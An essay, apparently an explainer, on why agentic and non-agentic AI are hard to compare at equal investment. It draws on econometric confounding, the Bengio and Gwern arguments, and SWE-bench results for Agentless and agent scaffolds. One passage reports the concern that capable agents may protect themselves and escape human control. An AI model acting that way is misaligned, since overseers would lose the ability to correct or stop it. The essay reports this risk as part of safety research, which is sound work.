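# Why it is hard to compare agentic and non-agentic AI at equal investment

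## What is being compared, and why the lead of agents is disputed

Most artificial intelligence in everyday use gives an answer and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. A spam filter labels a message, and a translation program returns a sentence. An AI agent also acts. It takes steps towards a goal through software tools or machines, and uses the results to choose its next steps. Game-playing programs and self-driving cars are older examples. Since about 2023, companies have spent heavily on a new kind of agent built on large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting neural networks behind chatbots. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading AI companies as increasingly focused on agents that could do almost any task a person can. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025)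 reports that the software firm Salesforce aimed to deploy a billion agents by the end of 2025.

On many tasks agents now outperform systems that only predict or advise, but this may be due to greater investment rather than to their ability to act. Investors and researchers put their effort where they expect results, so a promising design gets more spending, which then improves its results. Separating the effect of the design from the effect of the spending would require comparing agents and non-agents at equal investment, meaning the same computing, money, data and researchers' time. Researchers don't yet agree on which systems count as agents, which makes this comparison difficult.

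### One bug, three systems

Take a small job. A program crashes whenever a user enters a date in late February, and someone wants it repaired.

The simplest way is to paste the bug report and the relevant code into an LLM and ask for a corrected version. The model answers once. If the answer is wrong, the person finds out and asks again.

In a fixed pipeline, programmers write a sequence of model calls in advance. In one call the model names the files that probably contain the fault, in the next it identifies the faulty lines, and in another it writes ten candidate repairs. An ordinary script then runs the program's tests and keeps a candidate that passes. The model never determines what happens next, so a login bug would go through the same calls in the same order as any other bug.

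An agent gets the bug report, a command line and an instruction to fix the bug. It might open a file, run the program to reproduce the crash, read the error message, search for other code that uses the same date function, make an edit, run the tests, hit a new failure and undo the edit. It continues until the model outputs a message that the job is finished or the budget runs out. A scaffold, or harness, is the software that gives the model its tools, instructions and procedure.

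An agentic system chooses its own next steps, acts through tools or an environment, and uses the results to decide how to continue. A non-agentic system only predicts, answers or advises, or it is a pipeline, which runs model calls in an order that people fixed. Not everyone classifies pipelines as non-agentic. The AI company Anthropic distinguishes "workflows", in which predefined code directs the models and tools, from "agents", in which the model directs its own process, but it calls both "agentic systems". *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, finds that many writers rely on an older remark by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose textbook trained much of the field. They wrote that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of what it perceives and learns itself. This supports separating pipelines from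 agents, because a pipeline's designer supplies the whole plan.

The programmer Simon Willison complains in *Building effective agents* that most people who say "agents" assume everyone else shares their definition. A company's figure for "agentic" spending or success may therefore include many pipelines.

The three systems also use different amounts of computing. The single answer requires one model call, the pipeline requires a number of calls that its programmers can work out beforehand, and the agent requires a number that depends on how the job goes. If the agent repairs the bug where the single answer failed, the reason may be that it could react to the error message, or that it used thirty times the computing.

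### What the word "agentic" bundles together

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven definitions of AI agents, the oldest from 1995, and find autonomy in all of them. They divide agency into four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much the system affects its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. This scheme is meant for regulators. A cruder division is more useful for comparing designs, because engineers can change its parts one at a time.

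One part of the distinction is how a system is trained. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system receives a numerical reward for the results of its outputs or actions, and training adjusts it to increase that reward. The alternative is to train on fixed data, for instance by predicting the next word of a text. A second part is autonomy in use, meaning whether the running system picks its own next step. A third is the pursuit of goals. Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A model trained only to reproduce the distribution of human text has no such preference in their view, though instruction tuning and RL from human ratings typically give it one.

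A system can easily have some of these properties without the others. Bengio and colleagues point out that even an untuned LLM, which has had no reward training, can pursue a goal if a scaffold writes the goal into its input, since the model then produces what a person with that goal would presumably have written next. If the scaffold keeps looping, the system is also autonomous.

| System | Trained by reward | Picks its own next step in use | Favours an outcome |
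|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned LLM, asked once | No | No | No |
| Chat model tuned on human ratings, asked once | Yes | No | To a degree |
| Untuned LLM in a looping scaffold, with a goal in its input | No | Yes | Yes, while the scaffold runs |
| Coding agent with reward training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chess-move classifier whose top-rated move gets played | No | Yes | Disputed |

Some definitions of agency include ability itself. Bengio and colleagues name three "pillars" of agency, each a matter of degree: affordances (the range of actions open to the system), goal-directedness, and intelligence. Including intelligence suits their purpose, because they want to know which systems could be dangerous, and unintelligent agents mostly aren't. But in a comparison of how well agentic and non-agentic systems perform, it makes the finding that more agentic systems are more capable partly true by definition.

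A cleaner approach would vary only autonomy. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) does this in experiments on how people assign responsibility, using scenarios that change the AI's autonomy but not its efficacy, generality or goal complexity. Changing a written scenario this way takes only a few words, but adding a loop to real software also changes the computing bill and the instructions, and often the training.

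### The classifier that plays chess

The last row of the table comes from an argument about an example from Bengio and colleagues. They write that a chess-playing AI is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, while a classifier trained in the ordinary way (by log likelihood, which rewards only accurate probabilities) is not. In a discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* on the forum LessWrong, a critic replied that he could easily train a classifier to sort chess moves by quality. Calling its outputs "moves" would then make it an agent, he argued, without any change to the model.

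Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues built such a system in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position from 10 million human games, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained a network of 270 million parameters to sort moves into 128 bins by winning chance. The network plays no games during training and never searches ahead. To turn it into a player, they use it to score every legal move and play the one with the highest expected value. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

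The only difference between the classifier and the player is the instruction to take the maximum. If the instruction were to take the minimum, the same network would lose its games. So the critic seems right that nothing in the model settles the matter. Bengio and colleagues can fairly answer that they already said the preference for winning comes from how the classifier is used, and that a classifier on its own has none.

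Another participant in the thread gave a better defence of the distinction, based on how training selects outputs. At one extreme, he put a system that acts many times a second for years and is trained on a company's share price, so that it learns to push the world into certain states. At the other extreme, training scores each output directly, by something like truth, regardless of what people later do with it. RL on today's LLMs falls in between. The critic accepted the spectrum but thought people could easily turn a question-answering system into an agent by accident, as soon as anything consistently acts on its answers.

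For safety, the training signal may well be what matters, but a performance comparison also requires deciding which results count as agentic, and this is difficult in chess. In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, the classifier rated 2299. AlphaZero, an engine that learned by RL from games against itself, rated 2470 when it searched ahead, but its two networks rated only 1992 and 1777 without search. If systems are classified by training signal, a non-agentic system outperformed reward-trained networks without search, but if they are classified by what they do at the board, every entrant is an agent and the tournament has no bearing on agency. Ruoss and colleagues warn that the engines differ in training, inputs and search, and that a direct comparison carries many caveats. The classifier also learned from labels that took the equivalent of 8,864 days of running time on Stockfish, an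 engine that searches, and it is unclear whether to count that time as investment in prediction or in search.

### Merit, money or a shared engine

The independent researcher Gwern Branwen makes the fullest case that agents lead on merit in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay responds to a 2011 proposal by Holden Karnofsky, then a charity evaluator writing about AI risk. Karnofsky distinguished a "tool", which works out which action would score best and displays the answer, from an agent, which goes on to take that action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, and he thought very advanced AI could work the same way.

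Gwern's economic objection is that people want the task done. A driver wants to be at the destination, and good directions are only a substitute for that. A person who must approve each step also limits how fast the whole process can run. If human oversight takes up half the delay in a trading decision, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed.

The other half of the essay is about intelligence, and claims that acting makes a system better even at prediction. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiment to run will waste less effort on what it can already predict. Gwern cites a textbook case in which points on a line change from one class to another at an unknown cut-off. A learner given random labelled points needs on the order of 1/ε of them to reduce its error to ε. A learner that picks its own points can halve the interval containing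 the cut-off each time, so it needs on the order of log(1/ε). For an error of one in a thousand, picking the points reduces the number of labels needed from roughly a thousand to roughly ten.

There is also a short proof that an agent can do whatever a tool does, and sometimes more, because it can always decline to act and just answer. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a horizon long enough for the gains from exploration to make up for the losses. He also concedes that agents are harder to implement, may use data more or less efficiently, and can take much more computing to train. He claims that agents perform better in the limit, so the proof doesn't settle whether they perform better at a fixed, finite budget.

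The essay also uses a very broad idea of agency. It counts attention mechanisms, which let a network concentrate on the relevant parts of its input, as "actions". Every modern LLM has these mechanisms, including LLMs that Bengio and colleagues would call non-agentic. Gwern even argues that Google Maps has become a "secret agent", because its routes change the traffic and its owner constantly runs tests to increase usage. With a category this broad, agents will win nearly every comparison, and some of the winners will be systems that advocates of non-agentic AI are happy to build.

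Bengio and colleagues argue that capable agents may come to protect themselves and escape human control. They propose a "Scientist AI" that combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which gives the probability of an answer to a question. Bengio later founded the non-profit LawZero to build it. They argue that such a system could deliver many of the benefits of AI without agency, and their main example is scientific research. The system holds a probability distribution over competing theories and proposes the experiments that would best tell them apart, then people run the experiments and feed the results back to it. They cite protein structure prediction as progress that needed no agent. They attribute the dominance of agents to profit, national security and competition between laboratories, which they say select for ever more autonomous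 systems.

Competition could select for autonomy because autonomy works, so that explanation doesn't rule out Gwern's. Both sides think choosing experiments is valuable, but Gwern calls it agency, while Bengio and colleagues build it into a non-agent. Both also cite AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go by learning from human games and then became superhuman by playing itself. Gwern credits exploration by an agent. Bengio and colleagues credit the unlimited practice data that a known set of rules can generate, and they want to generate such data with a learned model of the world. They admit that this approach has done less well where the model has to be learned. They also admit that nobody, to their knowledge, has tried the necessary algorithms at the scale of today's leading systems, so their claim is a forecast about a design that had not yet received that level of investment.

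The computer scientist Boaz Barak offers a different reading in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023). He thinks LLMs supply intelligence as a forklift supplies strength. A person driving a forklift can outlift a champion strongwoman, and it makes sense to credit the strength to the person and the forklift together. In his view, predicting text produces the ability, and a comparatively small amount of tuning and prompting turns it into a chatbot or a trading agent. In the discussion below the post, he estimated that the predictor accounts for 99.9 per cent of the computing for models like GPT-3.5, and argued that nobody could take trillions of training steps if each meant acting and waiting for a reward. He wrote that tools and agents are more a matter of specialisation than competition. He did not claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits.

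One reply in the same exchange was that intelligence and agency are different things, but that the practical ways of getting either tend to produce both, because a network trained on diverse, difficult tasks will also learn a good picture of the world. The 99.9 per cent figure is also a remark from 2023 with no published calculation behind it, and laboratories have since put far more computing into RL. Still, the forklift raises an accounting problem whatever the percentage is. If a coding agent and a fixed pipeline both run on the same LLM, the cost of training that LLM belongs to both. Agency looks expensive if the agent is charged for that training, and looks like a cheap addition with large benefits if the training is left out.

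A good deal of policy depends on who is right. If agents lead mostly because of past spending, a government or funder that prefers non-agentic systems for safety could close much of the gap by moving money, and would be at a disadvantage only until the alternative caught up. Bengio and colleagues hope for something like this, since countries may find it easier to agree on limits if they can have the benefits another way. If agents lead mostly on merit, whoever holds back will keep losing research speed or business to rivals who don't, which is why Gwern regards a world of tool AIs as unstable. Barak's view suggests that the answer could differ from task to task. More money for prediction would then improve agents as well, and the remaining gap would be in jobs such as driving a car, where the customer is paying for the action.

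## How merit and investment become confounded

Whether agents lead on merit depends on how much performance money buys, and records of budgets and scores are a poor guide to that. A very small model shows why. Let P be a system's score on some set of tasks, I the total investment in its design in millions of dollars, and m the design's merit:

P = m + b · log10(I)

Here b is the number of points a tenfold rise in spending adds to the score. If b is 10, going from $100 million to $1 billion adds 10 points, as does going from $1 billion to $10 billion. Merit is the score the design would reach on $1 million, where the logarithm is zero. Because b is the same for every design, a design with 10 points more merit than another stays 10 points ahead whenever spending is equal. Real systems won't follow this formula exactly, but the difficulty appears even in this simple case.

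### One gap, several explanations

In an invented example, agentic design A has received $10 billion and scores 60, while non-agentic design N has received $100 million and scores 40. A leads by 20 points but has received 100 times as much investment, which is two tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase adds b points, A's lead in merit is 20 − 2b.

| Assumed b | Merit of A | Merit of N | A's lead in merit |
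|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 5 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 16 | −4 |

Every row fits both scores exactly. When b is 5, half of A's lead is merit, and when b is 10, none of it is. Testing both systems on ten thousand more tasks would make the 60 and the 40 more precise, but all four rows would still fit. This is a failure of identification, because two scores cannot determine three unknowns. *Endogeneity and Simultaneity*, Chalak and Hall's history of the subject in economics, traces the definition to Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 called an equation identified if the observed data determine its coefficients uniquely.

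If funding were unrelated to merit, an analyst could collect budgets and scores for a hundred designs, fit a line through the points, take its slope as b, and subtract the effect of spending from each score. But investors try hard to fund the better designs.

### When investors can see merit

Suppose investors have some success at this, so that

log10(I) = c + g · m + e

The number g measures how strongly funding follows merit, and c is a constant. The last term, e, covers everything unrelated to merit that affects funding, such as fashion or a founder's friendships.

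An ordinary regression of P on log10(I) gives a slope equal to the covariance of the two divided by the variance of log10(I). Writing x for log10(I), and using P = m + b·x:

Cov(x, P) = Cov(x, m) + b · Var(x)

Cov(x, m) = g · Var(m)

Var(x) = g² · Var(m) + Var(e)

Dividing the first line by the third gives

slope = b + g · Var(m) / (g² · Var(m) + Var(e))

So the slope is the true return plus an extra term, which is positive whenever investors favour merit. In lecture slides, the economist Scott Cunningham derives the general rule that leaving a variable out of a regression shifts the slope by that variable's effect on the outcome times its tendency to move with the variable that stays in. The variable left out here is merit, which nobody can observe directly.

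If b is 5, g is 0.2 and c is −4, with no noise, then A, with a merit of 40, attracts $10,000 million, and N, with a merit of 30, attracts $100 million, as in the example. The fitted slope is 5 + 1/0.2, which is 10. Every design lies on the line P = 20 + 10·log10(I), so the analyst sees a perfect fit and concludes that a tenfold rise in spending adds 10 points. A's spending is two tenfold steps above N's, so adjusting for it subtracts 20 points, which is A's whole lead. The adjustment has therefore removed A's real 10-point advantage in merit, because spending depended on merit.

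Without adjustment, agents would be credited with 20 points of merit, which is too much, but the adjustment leaves them with none, which is too little. Correcting for investment can therefore underestimate the merit of agents as well as overestimate it.

Noise in funding decisions makes the estimate better. If merit has a variance of 25 across designs and everything else stays the same, the results are these:

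| Var(e) | Typical departure of funding from merit | Fitted slope | A's merit lead after adjustment (true value 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | Tenfold | 7.5 | 5 |
| 4 | A hundredfold | 6 | 8 |

The less investors know, the more an outsider can learn from what they did. A larger sample does not help in the same way. With a million designs, the slope in the middle row would still be about 7.5, only estimated more precisely.

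The direction of the error still puts bounds on A's advantage in merit. If investors favour merit at all, the slope is too high and the adjusted lead is a minimum. If more money never lowers performance, the unadjusted lead is a maximum. In the noise-free case, A's advantage must then lie between 0 and 20 points, a range too wide to help a funder much.

Even these bounds depend on accurate spending figures. Random error in a measured budget pulls the estimated slope towards zero. The textbook chapter *Threats to Internal Validity of Multiple Regression Analysis* demonstrates this with simulated data whose true slope is 0.5. The estimate was 0.48 from clean data and 0.26 after adding measurement noise as large as the real variation. Error on that scale would cut the noise-free slope above from 10 to 5. That happens to be the right answer, but nobody could tell from the data that two errors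 had cancelled. Figures for spending on agents are surely noisy, since companies keep budgets private and some count fixed pipelines as agents.

Investors also look at scores directly, so performance feeds back into funding. Economists call this simultaneity, and *Chapter 16 notes*, a set of university lecture notes, illustrates it with police and crime. Would-be criminals respond to the number of police, while the city sets the number of police by looking at the crime rate. A plot of crime against police numbers reflects both decisions, so it can't isolate either one. An early lead in users may have a similar effect, bringing in money and improvements regardless of the system's merits.

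### What economists tried with farms and factories

Economists have faced a similar problem for more than eighty years when estimating how much output an extra worker or machine adds, because their data come from firms that chose their own workers and machines. *Identification Properties of Recent Production Function Estimators* (Ackerberg, Caves and Frazer, 2015) traces recognition of the problem to *Random Simultaneous Equations and the Theory of Production* (Marschak and Andrews, 1944). A firm knows things that the economist cannot see, such as the ability of its managers or, on a farm, the quality of the soil. A farmer with good soil may hire more workers because of it, and an economist who sees only the workers and the harvest will then credit the workers with part of the soil's effect. Gandhi, Navarro and Rivers describe productivity as "transmitted" to the choice of inputs, so the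 error is called transmission bias. In the AI comparison, merit corresponds to the soil and investment to the workers.

The most influential attempt to correct for this confounding comes from Pakes and Olley (1996), in *The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry*. After deregulation, telecommunications equipment firms decided how much to invest, and whether to close down, partly on the basis of their own productivity. The method assumes that of two firms with the same capital, the more productive one always invests more. An economist can then infer a firm's hidden productivity from its investment and control for it. Pakes and Olley report markedly different and more plausible estimates than the older procedures gave. Levinsohn and Petrin (2000), in *Estimating Production Functions Using Inputs to Control for Unobservables*, do the same with intermediate inputs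 instead of investment.

Applying the method to AI would mean inferring a design's merit from its funding. This requires merit to be the only cause of funding differences that an analyst can't measure. But if funding also depends on military demand or expected profit, as Bengio and colleagues believe, it reflects a mixture of causes and nobody can infer merit from it.

Ackerberg and colleagues found a further problem, which they call functional dependence. If the variables that stand in for productivity also determine how much labour a firm hires, then holding them constant leaves no variation in labour, and its effect is impossible to estimate. The noise-free example has the same problem. Designs of equal merit all have exactly the same budget, so comparing them cannot show what a bigger budget would have done.

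Closures introduce a separate bias. *Estimating Production Functions*, a set of lecture slides by Schrimpf (2025), notes that unproductive firms leave the data sooner, which biases the estimated effect of inputs downwards, more for capital than for labour. A rich firm can survive a bad period that would close a poor one, so the poor firms that survive are unusually productive. By the same reasoning, the cheap non-agentic designs that survive to be tested may be better than most of those once tried. This flattens the fitted line, while investors' knowledge of merit steepens it, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

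Following the same firm over time removes the effect of any advantage that never changes. Ackerberg and colleagues report that this method has worked badly in practice, often producing unreasonably low estimates of capital's effect on output. An AI design's merit is also likely to change as researchers find new ways to train it, and investment tends to increase just after they do.

Another approach uses input prices, which change what firms buy without changing how productive they are. But firms that buy the same inputs in the same market pay the same prices, as Schrimpf points out, and both kinds of AI run on much the same chips. An outside event would help if it cut one design's budget for reasons unrelated to its merit.

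### The well-funded exception

It may seem simpler to replace regression with a direct comparison between a leading agent and a non-agentic project with as much funding, if one exists.

In the noise-free example, any design with $10,000 million has a merit of 40, because only designs with that merit attract that much money. The rare non-agentic project with such a budget will therefore score 60, the same as A. This compares an ordinary agent with an exceptional non-agent, since the typical non-agentic design has a merit of only 30. Someone who overlooks this might conclude that agency adds nothing.

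Noise weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose non-agentic designs have an average merit of 30 and agents an average of 40, with merit following a bell curve with variance 25 within each group. Funding follows the same rule as before, with Var(e) at 1. A non-agentic project that raised $10,000 million will then have an expected merit of 35, and the matched gap will be 5 points instead of 10. Matching at low funding also understates the gap. An agent that could raise only $100 million is probably a poor agent, also with an expected merit of 35, so its expected lead over a typical non-agentic design is only 5 points.

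According to Heckman (2023), in *Principles Underlying Evaluation Estimators*, matching works only if, after the analyst has accounted for everything measured, the people making the choice either don't know how the alternatives would turn out or don't act on what they know. Investors in AI see prototypes and internal results, and they know the researchers. They funded the exceptional project because insiders expected more of it, and those expectations aren't in the public data.

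*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) diagrams the same problem. A treatment affects some variable Z, and a hidden factor affects both Z and the outcome. Comparing only cases with the same Z creates a link between the treatment and the hidden factor that didn't exist before. If agency is the treatment and funding is Z, the hidden factor might be the team's talent. Even if talent were spread evenly over both kinds of project, the non-agentic teams would be the more talented ones among projects with huge budgets, because they had to overcome investors' preference for agents.

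Labour economists faced a similar problem when they used twins to measure how schooling affects wages. Comparing twins controls for family background and, if they are identical, genes, but Bound and Solon point out in *Double Trouble* that something must still have caused one twin to get more schooling. Differences in birth weight between twins are associated with differences in both schooling and IQ, so twin comparisons are open to the same kind of error as ordinary ones. Griliches and Mairesse (1995), in *Production Functions*, complain more generally that researchers trying to avoid simultaneity have turned to "thinner and thinner slices of data", which makes other problems worse. A single matched pair of AI projects is an extreme case of such a slice.

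The reason for the funding matters more than its size. A non-agentic system that a donor funded out of concern for safety, without expecting it to perform especially well, would be a much better match for comparison than one that an investor funded after seeing a brilliant prototype.

### When money is part of the effect

If agents attract money because they are agents, that money is part of how choosing an agentic design improves performance. Statisticians call such a variable a mediator.

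In the version with b at 5, switching from N to A and letting investors react raises the score by 20 points, which is the total effect. Of those points, 10 would come even if the budget stayed the same, and the other 10 come from the extra funding. Cinelli and colleagues warn that controlling for a mediator blocks part of the effect when the analyst wants the total. A company choosing which product to develop in a market where money will keep flowing to agents has good reason to care about the total effect, which a comparison at equal investment would not measure.

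An equal-investment comparison seeks the controlled direct effect: the difference that the design makes when somebody sets the budget at a chosen level for both sides. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces the idea to a paper that Robins, a biostatistician, published in 1986. In the notation used here it is

direct effect at budget I = P(agentic, I) − P(non-agentic, I)

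The definition must include the budget because the answer can depend on it. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug. The drug does nothing if aspirin is fixed at zero, but it works if aspirin is fixed at a normal dose. Neither answer is more correct, since they describe different policies.

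Something similar could easily happen with agents, if training by trial and error pays off only at large scale. Give each design its own return to spending, again with invented numbers:

Agentic: P = 12 + 12 · log10(I)

Non-agentic: P = 30 + 5 · log10(I)

These lines also reproduce the original scores of 60 for the agent at $10,000 million and 40 for the non-agentic design at $100 million. With $100 million each, the agent would score 36 and lose by 4 points. With $10,000 million each, the non-agentic design would score 50 and the agent would win by 10. The lines cross at about $370 million. Each design's merit now depends on how much is invested, so anyone who says that one design is better has to name a budget.

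*Average Controlled and Average Natural Micro Direct Effects in Summary Causal Graphs* (2024) warns that the total effect minus the direct effect usually can't be interpreted as an indirect effect, which here would be the effect of money. In this example, the difference is 10 points if the direct effect is measured at the large budget and 24 if it is measured at the small one. Pearl's alternative, the natural direct effect, holds the mediator at the level it would have had without the treatment. Here that means giving the agent the $100 million that investors would have given a non-agentic design, which makes the natural direct effect −4 points.

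The controlled version has the practical advantage that, as Pearl notes, an experiment can estimate it by assigning both the treatment and the mediator at random. For AI, that means someone other than an investor has to set the budgets. Researchers can do this with thousands of dollars, but hardly with billions, and the two lines above show how the approach that wins a small experiment could lose at large scale.

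### Equal in what sense, and at which tasks

"Equal investment" can mean equal budgets this year, budgets as large as those of the leading systems, or equal total spending to date. People often switch between these meanings without noticing, although the comparison can give different results under each.

Suppose investors give each design $2,000 million over the next year. A's total investment rises to $12,000 million and N's to $2,100 million, so A's is still nearly six times as large. Even if the designs have equal merit, with b at 10, A will lead by 7.6 points at the end of the year. Ten years of equal funding at this rate would reduce the lead to 1.7 points. A government that funded both equally for one year and saw the agent win would learn little about merit.

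Equalising cumulative spending means giving N another $9,900 million before comparing it with the current version of A. This fits the model best, because I stands for everything spent on a design. However, it slightly favours N, because a dollar buys better chips today than it did several years ago, and N's developers can avoid mistakes already made in developing A. Comparing N with an early version of A, from when A had received only $100 million, would cost almost nothing, but the early A ran on older hardware, and the result would apply only to small budgets.

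A comparison at frontier scale would show what each design could do with the budgets of the largest laboratories. This is probably the comparison most people have in mind when they wonder whether the world has invested in the wrong design. It also has the least evidence, because nobody has spent that much on non-agentic AI.

The choice of tasks can matter just as much. Some tasks, such as repairing a program or booking a trip, require action, while others, such as estimating the chance that a drug will pass its trial, require judgement. Suppose A scores 80 on action tasks and 40 on judgement tasks, while N scores 20 and 60. In a test with equal numbers of each, A averages 60 and N averages 40, as in the example. If only a quarter of the tasks require action, both average 50. If even fewer do, N leads, although the systems and the investment in them are the same in all three tests.

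Investment also influences which tests get made. A company that sells agents has more reason to pay for a test of software repair than for a test of calibrated probabilities, and researchers tend to improve whatever they can measure. On tasks that require action, a non-agentic system can compete only if a person or a script carries out its advice, and evaluators must then decide whether to count that person's wages as investment. Excluding the wages makes the comparison too favorable to the non-agentic system, but letting no one act on its advice guarantees that the agent wins.

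### Spending that helps both sides

Spending on one AI design often improves its rival too, a spillover that the model leaves out by making each design's score depend only on its own budget. Better chips help both designs, and training an AI system to work as a coding agent can also improve the answers it gives in one attempt.

The largest shared item is pretraining, the text-prediction stage that in Barak's view produces an LLM's ability. Suppose that $8,000 million of A's $10,000 million paid for pretraining, and that N runs on the same LLM with an additional $100 million of its own investment. There are at least three ways to count the investment in each system. The table keeps b at 5.

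| Who pays for pretraining | Investment in A, $ million | Investment in N, $ million | Points due to spending | A's lead in merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Both, in full | 10,000 | 8,100 | 0.5 | 19.5 |
| Neither | 2,000 | 100 | 6.5 | 13.5 |

A's lead in merit nearly doubles between the top row and the middle one, although only the accounting has changed. Splitting the shared cost doesn't help, because any split is arbitrary. A farmer who raises sheep for wool and mutton has the same problem with the cost of feed, because the same feed produces both and no fact about the sheep determines how much of it went into the wool.

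If chatbots alone would have justified the cost of developing the LLM, then agents benefited from an investment that would have been made without them. If companies paid for the LLM only because they expected to sell agents, then non-agentic systems benefited from the expected demand for agents, and they would be worse in a world without agents. Budgets and scores from the actual world don't show which case is true.

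Spillovers also hide the effect of investment. If each dollar spent on agents improved agentic and non-agentic systems equally, the gap between them would stay the same at any budget. An analyst who looked only at the gap might conclude that investment hardly matters, even though both designs depended on it.

Starting both designs from the same pretrained LLM avoids the accounting problem and is the practical choice for most experiments. But it narrows the question to what agentic training and tools add to an existing LLM. This excludes any non-agentic design that needs a different kind of pretraining, as Bengio's Scientist AI might.

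## One coding benchmark, with and without an agent

Software repair is well suited to comparing an agent with a pipeline built on the same LLM, because both can attempt the same bug and a computer can check the result. Most of these experiments use SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from open-source projects. *UTBoost* (2025) describes the procedure. Each task contains a project's code from before a bug was repaired and an issue, which is the written report of the bug. The system must produce a patch, a set of edits to the code. The benchmark then runs tests written by the project's developers, which the system has not seen. Some of these tests failed before the developers' own repair and must now pass. The others already passed and must still pass, which catches patches that fix one thing and break another.

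The full test set has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, but most comparisons use a smaller set, such as SWE-bench Lite (300 tasks) or SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks). OpenAI released Verified after 93 professional developers checked tasks for clear descriptions and fair tests. A system's score is the share of tasks in which every test passes.

### How Agentless repairs a bug

In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked whether this work needs agents. They thought the LLMs of the time made poor agents, because a model could take 30 or 40 turns over one bug, pick a bad action early, and fail to notice when the feedback was misleading. They built a fixed pipeline instead, also called Agentless.

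Agentless first narrows the search from the whole project to a few lines. A script prints the tree of folder and file names, and the LLM lists the files that look suspicious from their names. A separate search compares the issue with pieces of the code using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for similar texts. The script combines the two lists and keeps three files. The model then gets a skeleton of each file, which shows little more than its class and function headings, and picks the parts to examine. Finally, it reads those parts in full and names the places to edit. Agentless runs this last step four times and keeps the four answers separate.

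For each of the four answers, the model receives the chosen places with ten lines of code on either side and writes ten patches, 40 in all. Each patch contains the old lines and their replacements. This format costs less than rewriting a whole file and makes the model less likely to invent things.

The pipeline must then submit one patch without access to the benchmark's own tests. The model writes 40 small programs meant to reproduce the reported fault. The script discards any that don't show the fault in the original code, and keeps the most common of the rest as its reproduction test. It then runs the project's existing tests on the patches, leaving out tests that the model predicts a correct repair would change, and keeps the patches that break the fewest. It runs the reproduction test on those. If several pass, the script submits the one that appears most often, ignoring differences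 in spacing and comments.

Like an agent, Agentless therefore runs code and uses the results, but it uses them only to choose which patch to keep. It never gives the model the failed tests, so the model can't revise a patch in response to them.

### The result in 2024

Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, Agentless repaired 96 of the 300 Lite tasks, or 32.0 per cent, at an average cost of $0.70 each. This was the best result among the open-source systems that Xia and colleagues compared. SWE-agent, an open-source agent, repaired 55 with the same model at $2.53 each. It also used about 498,000 tokens (the pieces of words that LLMs read and write) per task, against about 78,000 for Agentless. Because the agent repaired fewer tasks with more than six times as many tokens, it would still compare worse however the computing used to run the model was priced.

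Other agents did much better with GPT-4o. The open-source AutoCodeRover-v2 solved 92 tasks, and the commercial MentatBot solved 114. Eight commercial systems finished above Agentless, though one was built on an earlier version of Agentless and most did not disclose their models. The agents using GPT-4o solved between 55 and 114 tasks, so choosing a different agent could reverse the comparison's result.

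Non-agentic systems also varied. A simple baseline that found likely files by keyword and asked GPT-4 for a patch in a single attempt repaired only 8 tasks. Agentless repaired 77 when it chose among the 40 patches by majority vote alone, 81 when it also used the project's existing tests, and 96 when it added the reproduction tests. Perfect selection among the patches would have repaired 126. About a fifth of the repairs in the headline result therefore depended on running code, which many people would regard as the agent's advantage.

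Xia and colleagues also found that the commercial agents did better than Agentless on issues that gave no clue to the location of the fault, which they attribute to the agents' code-search tools. One would expect autonomy to help here, since an agent can change the direction of its search after each result.

The benchmark already had flaws. Xia and colleagues checked the Lite issues by hand and found that 4.3 per cent contained the exact repair, 10.0 per cent lacked information needed to solve the task, and 5.0 per cent proposed a misleading solution. Removing these left 249 tasks. Agentless solved 84 of them and stayed in ninth place, so the flaws don't explain its rank.

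### One model in two scaffolds

OpenAI (2025) reports two scores on SWE-bench Verified in its system card for o3-mini, a model it released in January 2025. The model scored 39 per cent with Agentless and 61 per cent with an internal tool scaffold that OpenAI designed for editing files and debugging over repeated steps. The 22-point gap, on nearly the same model, looks like strong evidence that agency helps.

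The two runs also differed in model version and scoring. The tool scaffold ran on a slightly different checkpoint, a version of the model saved before its final release. OpenAI gave Agentless five tries per task and averaged over those that produced a non-empty patch, while for the tool scaffold it averaged over four tries. Leaving out empty patches can only raise Agentless's score. Averaging over single patches probably lowers it by more, because the full pipeline submits the best patch it can find among 40, and the average doesn't include the benefit of that selection.

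OpenAI also built the tool scaffold and presumably knew what suited its models, while Xia and colleagues had developed Agentless on GPT-4o. A poorly fitting scaffold can ruin an agent's score as well. On another test in the same document, which measured whether models could reproduce code changes by OpenAI's staff, o3-mini scored 0 per cent. OpenAI suspected that the model was getting the format of its tool calls wrong, since it kept calling a tool that did not exist. The 22 points therefore combine the effects of autonomy, scaffold design and the missing selection step, and the published figures can't separate them.

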